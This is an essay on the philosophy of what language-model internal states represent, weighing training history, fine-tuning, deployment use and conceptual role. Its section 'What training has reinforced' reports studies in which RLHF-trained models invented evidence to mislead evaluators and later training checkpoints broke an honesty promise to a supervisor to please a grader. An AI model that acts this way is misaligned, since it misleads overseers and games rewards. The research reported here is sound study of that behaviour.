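Suppose a model is asked to write a program that gives the number of days in a year, and is rewarded if the program passes tests for 2023 and 2024. A program that counts every fourth year as a leap year correctly gives 365 and 366, so it earns the reward, but it also gives 366 for 1900, which had 365 days. The reward depends on what the program does with the two tested years, even if everyone who reads the program misjudges it. Training on such rewards could therefore favor states that track how programs behave, though only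 in the kinds of cases the tests cover.

A proof checker is much less likely to accept a wrong answer. But the text of a proof determines whether each step follows, much as the list of moves determines the board in Othello. Checked proofs are therefore good evidence that training can reward correctness, but weaker evidence that it can make a model's states about something beyond the text.

If the person who writes an answer key thinks that Lagos is the capital of Nigeria, an automatic check against that key rewards the same mistake as the raters did. For most of what people write about, a check needs facts that someone has already collected, so it can repeat errors in those facts. A task can avoid this problem if its reward depends on a real outcome. For example, a model that has to send a letter to an embassy, and is rewarded only if the embassy confirms that it arrived, needs the real address.

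Training a model to control a robot can involve physical objects. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which learn from images, language, the robot's joint positions and records of its movements. They argue that training keeps some of these systems' states because those states help the robot change the world as the task requires. SayCan differs because its language model learned nothing from the robot's successes and failures.

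However, the argument depends on how developers score the training. If they reward a robot's network only for matching recorded movements, the network is in much the same position as the S-model, which learned to predict recordings of people's lives. A cup affects the recording, but an identical recording would produce the same score even if there had never been a cup. If the reward depends on whether the cup ends up on the shelf, the cup helps to explain which states training kept.

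Even then, AI training always relies on a detector, such as a camera, to register that the cup is on the shelf, and a fake could fool it. In evolution the final test is survival, and a toad can't survive on something that merely looks like food. The case that a model's states are about cups gets stronger as the detector's mistakes get rarer, but it never becomes quite the same as the case that a toad's states are about food.

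Systems that use tools raise a further difficulty, which Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open. A model may work with a search engine, a store of notes and a program that runs its code. If training rewards what they achieve together, it is unclear whether the resulting content belongs to a state of the model or to a state of the whole system.

### What training has reinforced

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on ratings makes answers more accurate or only more convincing. In one task, a model with 7 billion weights read a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In another, a model wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked.

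The researchers trained the answering model once with a reward model based on general preferences between chatbots' answers and once with one based on judgements of arguments about such passages. The share of answers that evaluators accepted rose by 9.4 percentage points with the first reward model and by 6.0 points with the second. The share of programs accepted rose by 14.3 points. The share of correct answers and programs barely changed.

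Evaluators also became worse at spotting mistakes. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training with the specific reward model, they accepted 41.0% of the earlier answers and 65.1% of the later ones. The trained model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions. The specific reward model imitated the judgements of people who had no time limit, so their haste does not explain the result, though the reward model may have imitated them badly.

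In the programming task, Wen and colleagues based the reward on tests rather than human judgements. They had noticed that evaluators mostly tried a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of the 34 or so tests available for a typical problem. Evaluators' judgements correlated more strongly with this reward (0.59) than with correctness, measured by passing all the tests (0.49). Training on the two easy tests produced programs that were harder to read and still failed on other inputs.

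These results are evidence against any simple claim that training on ratings selects for truth. They fit the view that the states are about what people accept, but they also fit the more modest view that the model learned which style of argument earns reward. It could learn this without any state about the people who read the argument, just as a dog can learn to sit up for food without representing what its owner likes.

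Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for states about the grader, the process that scores a model's outputs. A model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader by fine-tuning two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards one kind of behaviour and the developers want another, and the other set reversed the two. If the model follows the grader, the two copies should behave differently.

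The researchers did not simply state the grader's preferences in a prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or recognize a test. They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish its work only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it after reading that the grader rewards honesty |
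|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference rose from 16 to 78 percentage points. In 14 coding tests, the documents described preferences about style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average, the models followed the grader more as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied from test to test. When the documents described conflicting preferences of two other parties, such as users and developers, the models' choices changed much less during training, so training didn't just make the models more responsive to anything they had read.

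This is better evidence of states about a grader than Wen and colleagues' results, because the researchers changed what the model took the grader to want and its behaviour changed accordingly. Højmark and colleagues also suggest that training would favour such states because a single mechanism for working out what the grader wants can earn reward in many different tasks.

A model trained to satisfy a grader can still track other things. In an example that Højmark and colleagues selected, a user asks for an odd number, but a note in the input shows that the grader rewards even ones, and the model gives an even number. To do this, it has to distinguish odd numbers from even ones. Likewise, a model that writes a program to satisfy a grader usually has to determine what the program will do. The whole system may have the task of satisfying the grader while some of its parts track numbers and programs,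 just as a base model could track cities in order to predict words.

### New states or old ones?

If fine-tuning builds new states, we can ask what it selected them for. If it mostly puts existing states to new uses, how they formed during pretraining matters too.

The reward formula gives some reason to expect fine-tuning to reuse the model's existing internal states. The best new probability for an answer is its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward, so fine-tuning shifts probability only among answers the model could already give. But the formula covers only outputs, and a model could produce the same outputs after rearranging its internal states.

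In two studies discussed earlier, fine-tuning also seems to have changed how models used answers they already contained. Fine-tuning on true answers to some questions made Joshi and colleagues' model more truthful on unrelated ones. Probes could usually still read the right answers from Mallen and colleagues' models when the models made mistakes for "Bob".

Fine-tuning may also strengthen a sensitivity to graders that a model already has. Højmark and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights, before and after training that rewarded it for cheating on tests. On average, documents about the grader shifted the model's behaviour in the grader's favour by 33 percentage points before this training and 86 points after it. The original model had already been fine-tuned, so this doesn't show that the sensitivity came from pretraining.

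None of these experiments follows a single state from pretraining through fine-tuning. A more direct test would be to edit a state in the base model so that it names a different capital, fine-tune the model, and repeat the edit. If the edit still changed the answer in the same way, fine-tuning would probably have kept the state. If the edit no longer changed the answer, the fine-tuned model would be using something else, even if a probe could still read the capital from the old state.

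A probing method that works on one model may fail on another. Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading answers with a method that had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. It did no better than chance at detecting wrong outputs from models trained on ratings. Those models may have had no state that marked an output as wrong, or the method may have missed it.

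### Old states with new functions

Old traits often gain new uses as species evolve. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm, or helped them to display, before any of them could fly. In birds, feathers now have two functions, flight and warmth. Two of the small bones in our middle ear were part of the jaw joint in our distant ancestors. They now carry sound and have nothing to do with chewing, so it would be strange to call them defective because they can't support a jaw.

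The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 1994 that a trait's function depends on what has kept it in place in the recent past. His account correctly implies that warmth is still a function of feathers, because selection still favours it, and that chewing is no longer a function of the ear bones, because selection stopped favouring it long ago.

On this account, a reused state in a language model keeps its old function only if later training continues to support it. The penalty for departing from the old probabilities provides some support, because it keeps the model's predictions close to what they were. But it compares them with the model's earlier predictions, not with text that people wrote. An old state can also remain in the model without any support from recent training, because fine-tuning has little effect on weights that make no difference to the reward. In animals, by contrast,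 mutations gradually damage traits that are no longer needed, which is one explanation of why some cave fish are blind.

Fine-tuning can give a state a new function without changing what the state is about. Similarly, a thermometer that once warned a gardener of frost and now controls a heater still measures temperature. Suppose pretraining selected a state for tracking capital cities because this helped predict what writers would say, and fine-tuning kept it because it helps answer questions. The state would have a new purpose but would still be about capital cities.

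Consumer-based theories allow content to change more easily. In Papineau's example, vervet monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard alarm. If the leopards died out and the monkeys began to give the same alarm for packs of wild dogs, running into a tree would still protect them. After enough generations, the monkeys would still respond to the call because doing so protected them from dogs. On these theories, the call would then be about dogs, even though it sounded the same. Its content need not have changed on a particular day.

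Fine-tuning can change a state's consumers in the same way. A base model's later layers might combine a state for Canberra with an estimate of how many writers will put "Sydney". After fine-tuning, they might answer "Canberra" without using that estimate. But if the new use succeeds whenever a rater approves, the theory seems to make the state about approval, for the same reason that it seemed to make the base model's states about words. Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's states have contents that don't match any human concept. A state that helped first to predict writers, then to please raters and finally to pass tests might be an example.

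If a state's first function was to track what most writers say, fine-tuning can make it about something else, such as the facts, only by including cases where the two differ. Training on questions that writers and raters all answer correctly reinforces a state about the usual answer as much as a state about the facts. Raters who know more than most writers can favour the facts over the usual answer, but where they are wrong, they favour their own opinion.

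A check that runs a program can favour the facts over what writers and raters believe. In current versions of Python, rounding 2.5 to the nearest whole number gives 2, because Python rounds a number that is exactly halfway to the nearest even one. Many people would expect 3. Suppose that most writers and raters made this mistake. A model that relied on either group would write programs that failed the tests, while a model with a state that tracked what Python does would write programs that passed.

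## What follows if training history does not fix content?

A history-based theory can imply that two models with identical weights have states about different things. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, describes a base model so good that fine-tuning changes none of its weights. Anyone who thinks only fine-tuning connects a model's states to the world must say that a state pointing to Canberra is about Australia in the fine-tuned model but not in an untouched copy. Søgaard considers this absurd, because developers constantly copy models and back them up.

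History can matter even when it leaves no trace, since a perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery. But two models that differ only in their training history would respond identically to every text, so a difference in content between them could not help anyone predict what they do. Several philosophers have proposed that something other than training fixes content, and their proposals imply different contents for the state that leads a model to predict "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is".

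### What people use the model for

In *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), Iwan Williams proposes an alternative to history-based functions. On this account, a system has the "deployment function" of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. If a company uses a base model to answer factual questions, answering them is one of the model's functions, even though its developers trained it only to predict text.

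Engineers don't know what most parts of a network do, so it is not obvious how their purposes could give those parts functions. Williams answers with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. The minerals helped by forming plates, so Williams holds that this was their function. Likewise, if part of a model helps it answer questions by carrying information about capitals, carrying that information is the part's function, and the part misrepresents if it indicates that Sydney is Australia's capital.

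Williams argues that the view that training history does not fix content suits researchers who study how models work internally. They usually want to explain why a model succeeds or fails at its current task, which may not be the task it was trained on.

To test the account, suppose a quiz company and a team of education researchers use the same base model. The company wants the capital of Australia, while the researchers want to know what ten-year-olds will write, which is usually "Sydney". An output of "Sydney" is then a failure for the company and a success for the researchers. Whether the two uses also give the model's internal states different contents depends on how the model works:

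- If the model identifies the capital and then adjusts for the writer, its state for the capital does the same job in both uses. That state is about Australia even when the researchers use it to predict a child's mistake.
- If the model relies on a state for the usual answer, that state helps the researchers by tracking what people write. It also helps the company, but only because the usual answer is often true.

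In the second case, it is unclear whether the company's purpose makes the state about capitals. A quiz contestant who asks the audience for help wants a fact, but the display of votes still shows what the audience thinks. We can use the company's purpose to judge when the model's answer is wrong, but not to determine whether a state contributes to right answers by tracking the facts or by tracking opinion. Appealing to the model's function in deployment therefore does not solve the problem of near and far causes.

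Søgaard's difficulty also remains. Two identical models could have states about different things because their users differ, rather than their pasts. If the company and the researchers shared the output of a single run, the same state might be wrong for one and correct for the other. Williams could accept this by making content relative to a use, but then we would have to say whose use we mean whenever we ask what the state is about.

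### How the states affect one another

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) defends a version of conceptual role theory, which holds that meaning comes from relations among internal states. Its example is the idea of a postage stamp. We can imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps too small to see and stamps that exist only online, so no list of actual stamps could give the idea its meaning. These stamps share a role, in that someone pays for a stamp so that a letter will be delivered. A system that relates stamps to payment, letters and delivery in the right way has at least part of the idea.

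On this view, we have to work out what a model's states mean from how they affect one another, not from its training data or objective. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", and researchers edit the state responsible so that the model produces "Sydney" instead. If its other outputs also place the parliament and the foreign embassies in Sydney, the state has much of the role that the idea of a capital has in people's thinking. If only that completion changes, the state's role is closer to a habit of completing one phrase.

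The relations among a model's states distinguish an idea of a capital from a simple word association, but they don't by themselves connect the idea to Australia. A long fantasy novel can give an invented country a capital, a parliament and embassies, and the states for these could be related in the same way. The same relations can also fit two different worlds equally well, as with the weather reporters who swapped "wet" and "dry".

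Piantadosi and Hill do not think this makes the states meaningless. They treat reference, the connection between a word and a thing, as one optional aspect of a conceptual role, and hold that the right relations can let someone work out what a word refers to. They point out that researchers have aligned word vectors from different languages well enough to translate between them without a dictionary, because the pattern of relations was enough to show which words matched. Søgaard uses similar results to argue that models can have "weak" referential semantics, which connects their states to another representation of the world, such as images or another language. Showing that the states connect to the world itself would need a further argument.

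### Where more learning would lead

Cameron Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (2022) bases a state's content on future learning instead of the past. On this theory, a state is about whatever further learning from errors would probably make it track better, if learning changed it at all. Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a "big kitty". She could not yet tell cats from tigers, but Buckner holds that her idea was already about cats, because correcting her mistakes would lead her to apply it only to cats. A frog that never learns to stop snapping at pellets has no content of this kind, according to the theory.

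Buckner developed the theory for whole animals and did not apply it to states inside a language model. He also excluded learning in which someone outside the system supplies the right answer, because that person's knowledge would then account for what the theory is supposed to explain. Pretraining fits this restriction better than fine-tuning on ratings, since the text itself shows whether a prediction was wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière, by contrast, think fine-tuning provides the clearest cases of states about the world.

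If the one-weight model in the simplest example gave the correct answer, "Canberra", a probability of 99% when only 70% of writers write it, more pretraining would lower that probability towards 70%. If the Canberra state directly sets this probability, the theory implies that the state is about how often writers write "Canberra".

More training could have a different effect on a state further from the output. Suppose Australia moved its capital to Melbourne. New articles would report the move, and more pretraining would probably shift the state for the capital towards Melbourne. But a hoax that fooled nearly every writer could cause much the same shift. The two cases would differ in text that the hoax did not affect, such as letters from ambassadors whose embassies had stayed in Canberra. Buckner's theory favours reading the state as about the world only if future text contains enough such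 evidence to correct a state that follows popular opinion.

It is also unclear which future to consider. The weights of most chatbots stay fixed while people use them, so one could compare a chatbot to the frog. We could instead ask what would happen if training resumed, but the answer depends on the kind of training. More web pages would push a state towards what people write, while more ratings would push it towards what raters approve. The theory requires one of these to be the state's most likely future, and which one it is may depend on the developer's plans.

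### What the printed words refer to

Some philosophers think a model's words can be about the world whatever its internal states are about. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine a student named Luke whose only belief about the mathematician Peano is that he proved arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in sand would not refer to anyone.

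If a language model belongs to a community whose use of words fixes their meaning, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is a false sentence about Australia when the model prints it, even if the state that produced it tracked only word frequencies. The community's history can also distinguish models whose internal states are related to one another in the same way. If people had always used "wet" for dry weather, a model trained on their reports would use the word for dry weather too, although its weights might be the same as those of a model trained on our reports.

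Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that models belong to the community. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that, according to Saul Kripke, a speaker can borrow a name only by intending to use it as other people do. Mandelkern and Linzen reply to a stronger demand, that the speaker's intention must itself pick out the right person. Their counterexample is Luke, who means to talk about whoever proved incompleteness but refers to Peano. That reply does not show that a speaker can borrow a name without the simpler intention to use it as others do. If a model needs that intention, we still have to ask about its internal states.

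In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod argues that we should judge models by theories of language, because they process language. One of these theories is Gareth Evans's account of names, which distinguishes people who maintain a name's connection to a thing from people who just pick up the name. Grindrod concludes that a model can use names meaningfully but cannot maintain their connection to things. It could use "Canberra" to refer to the city, but the people who deal with the city would keep the name attached to it.

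Grindrod also doubts that fine-tuning could give a model's states content they lacked before, because fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure and pretraining produces most of the model's abilities. This argument was more persuasive when Grindrod made it in 2024. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that fine-tuning has since become increasingly central to what models can do.

### A model of appropriate text

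A map of Lisbon represents Lisbon even if a tourist tries to use it in Brussels. Ruyant uses this example in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* to argue that users' intentions alone don't determine what something represents. If they did, nobody could misuse a map. Ruyant thinks that norms of appropriate use determine what something represents, and these can come from a model's makers, institutions or established practice.

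When a model continues "Venus is a" with "planet", its output could stand for a kind of astronomical object or for an English word. Ruyant argues that it stands for the word, because developers train the model on texts and call it a language model, and because many of its tokens are pieces of words that correspond to nothing in the world. On this view, the model represents a class of appropriate texts, which its developers define by filtering the training data and fine-tuning the model. A conversation with a chatbot is then a kind of fiction, in which the model helps the user imagine how a suitable conversation would go.

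Ruyant's view is about the whole model, but we can extend it to the Canberra state. The state would then be correct if appropriate texts continue with "Canberra". Appropriate factual articles do, because the makers want such articles to be accurate. In a joke quiz, "Sydney" might be appropriate. Which city is the capital affects what counts as correct, but only through the makers' standards for texts.

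The argument from tokens is rather weak. The tokens "Can" and "berra" do not stand for parts of the city, but neither do the letters on a road sign, and the sign still names Canberra. The argument from training data also has a gap. Ruyant says that a network trained on molecular data represents molecules, but such data are also records made by instruments and the people who run them.

Ruyant and Williams disagree most clearly about the quiz company. Williams holds that using a base model to answer factual questions gives it that function. Ruyant considers it a misuse to treat the model's output as a direct description of the world, however many people do it and however much vendors encourage it. But Ruyant also allows that established practice can create norms. If enough people rely on models for facts, and developers design for that use, it becomes harder to explain why the norm is still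 only about text.

### More than one right answer

Perhaps nothing determines a single content for the Canberra state. Biologists seem to manage without settling such questions. In a talk at the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, Basile Jeannet discussed a type of auditory cell in moths. One study describes the cell as responding to bats' calls, another describes its activity as representing the risk from bats, and a third mentions ultrasound. Jeannet concludes that we cannot test theories of content simply by checking them against what scientists write. An AI researcher who says that a state represents capitals may likewise never have considered whether it represents the usual answer instead.

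One response is that the right description depends on what we want to explain, much as Egan thinks we assign prices to a cash register's states to suit our interests. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* (2025) disagrees, arguing that content is sometimes part of the scientific theory itself and not just a convenient way of presenting it.

A second response is that different things fix the content of different states. Søgaard suggests that a model's internal map of colours may be enough for colour concepts, while names get their reference through a community. Buckner allows several kinds of content, produced by evolution, simple learning and more flexible correction of errors. The word "Canberra" in a model's output could then refer to the city through the community, while the state that selected the word tracked the usual answer.

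Even if we accept several descriptions of a model's state, it matters which one we use. P1's *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, a Danish research programme, suggests that identifying the contents of a medical model's states could reveal hidden biases. Suppose a state in a diagnostic model correlates with heart disease. It might track the disease, or it might track what doctors usually write about patients with certain symptoms. The two descriptions give the same predictions for most patients, but not for a group whose heart disease doctors often miss. A hospital needs to know which description predicts the model's behaviour for that group, whichever theory of content is correct.

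In such cases, we can answer only part of the question by experiment. In the weather report example, we predicted the same behaviour from the model whether we described its state as about the weather or about the passage. The two descriptions differed only on when the state was wrong. If most reporters write "wet" on a dry day, a pluralist can say that the state is wrong for someone who wants to know the weather and correct for someone who wants to predict the next report. This is reasonable advice to users, but a pluralist who says it gives up the idea that the state has its own standard of correctness, which history-based theories were meant to explain.

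### Contents that match no human concept

Model states may also be about something other than words, writers or the world. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways AI could be unfamiliar. Its states could have contents that human thoughts don't have, and whatever gives its states their contents could differ from what gives our thoughts theirs. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the first possibility is especially worth taking seriously because models have such unusual training histories and standards of success.

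Suppose one state becomes active for Canberra, Ottawa, Brasília and Abuja, but not for Paris or Tokyo. It might track something like "a capital that people tend to get wrong", which would help a model predict both accurate articles and common mistakes during pretraining. The state would depend partly on where governments sit and partly on what people believe, so none of the three original candidates would describe it. It could still be wrong, for instance if it became active for Paris.

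We can put this content into words, but the content of other states might have no short description. Researchers could still investigate those states by changing them and predicting the effects. If the description suggested here is right, switching the state on for France should make the model predict that more writers will name the wrong city, while its own answer stays Paris.

In another talk at ESPP, Coelho Mollo argued that existing theories of representation are unlikely to fit AI systems unchanged. Anyone adapting one would have to show that the systems' states are about the world and not merely about people's representations of it. A completely new theory might not require this, but it might differ so much from theories of minds that methods from cognitive science would no longer suit AI.
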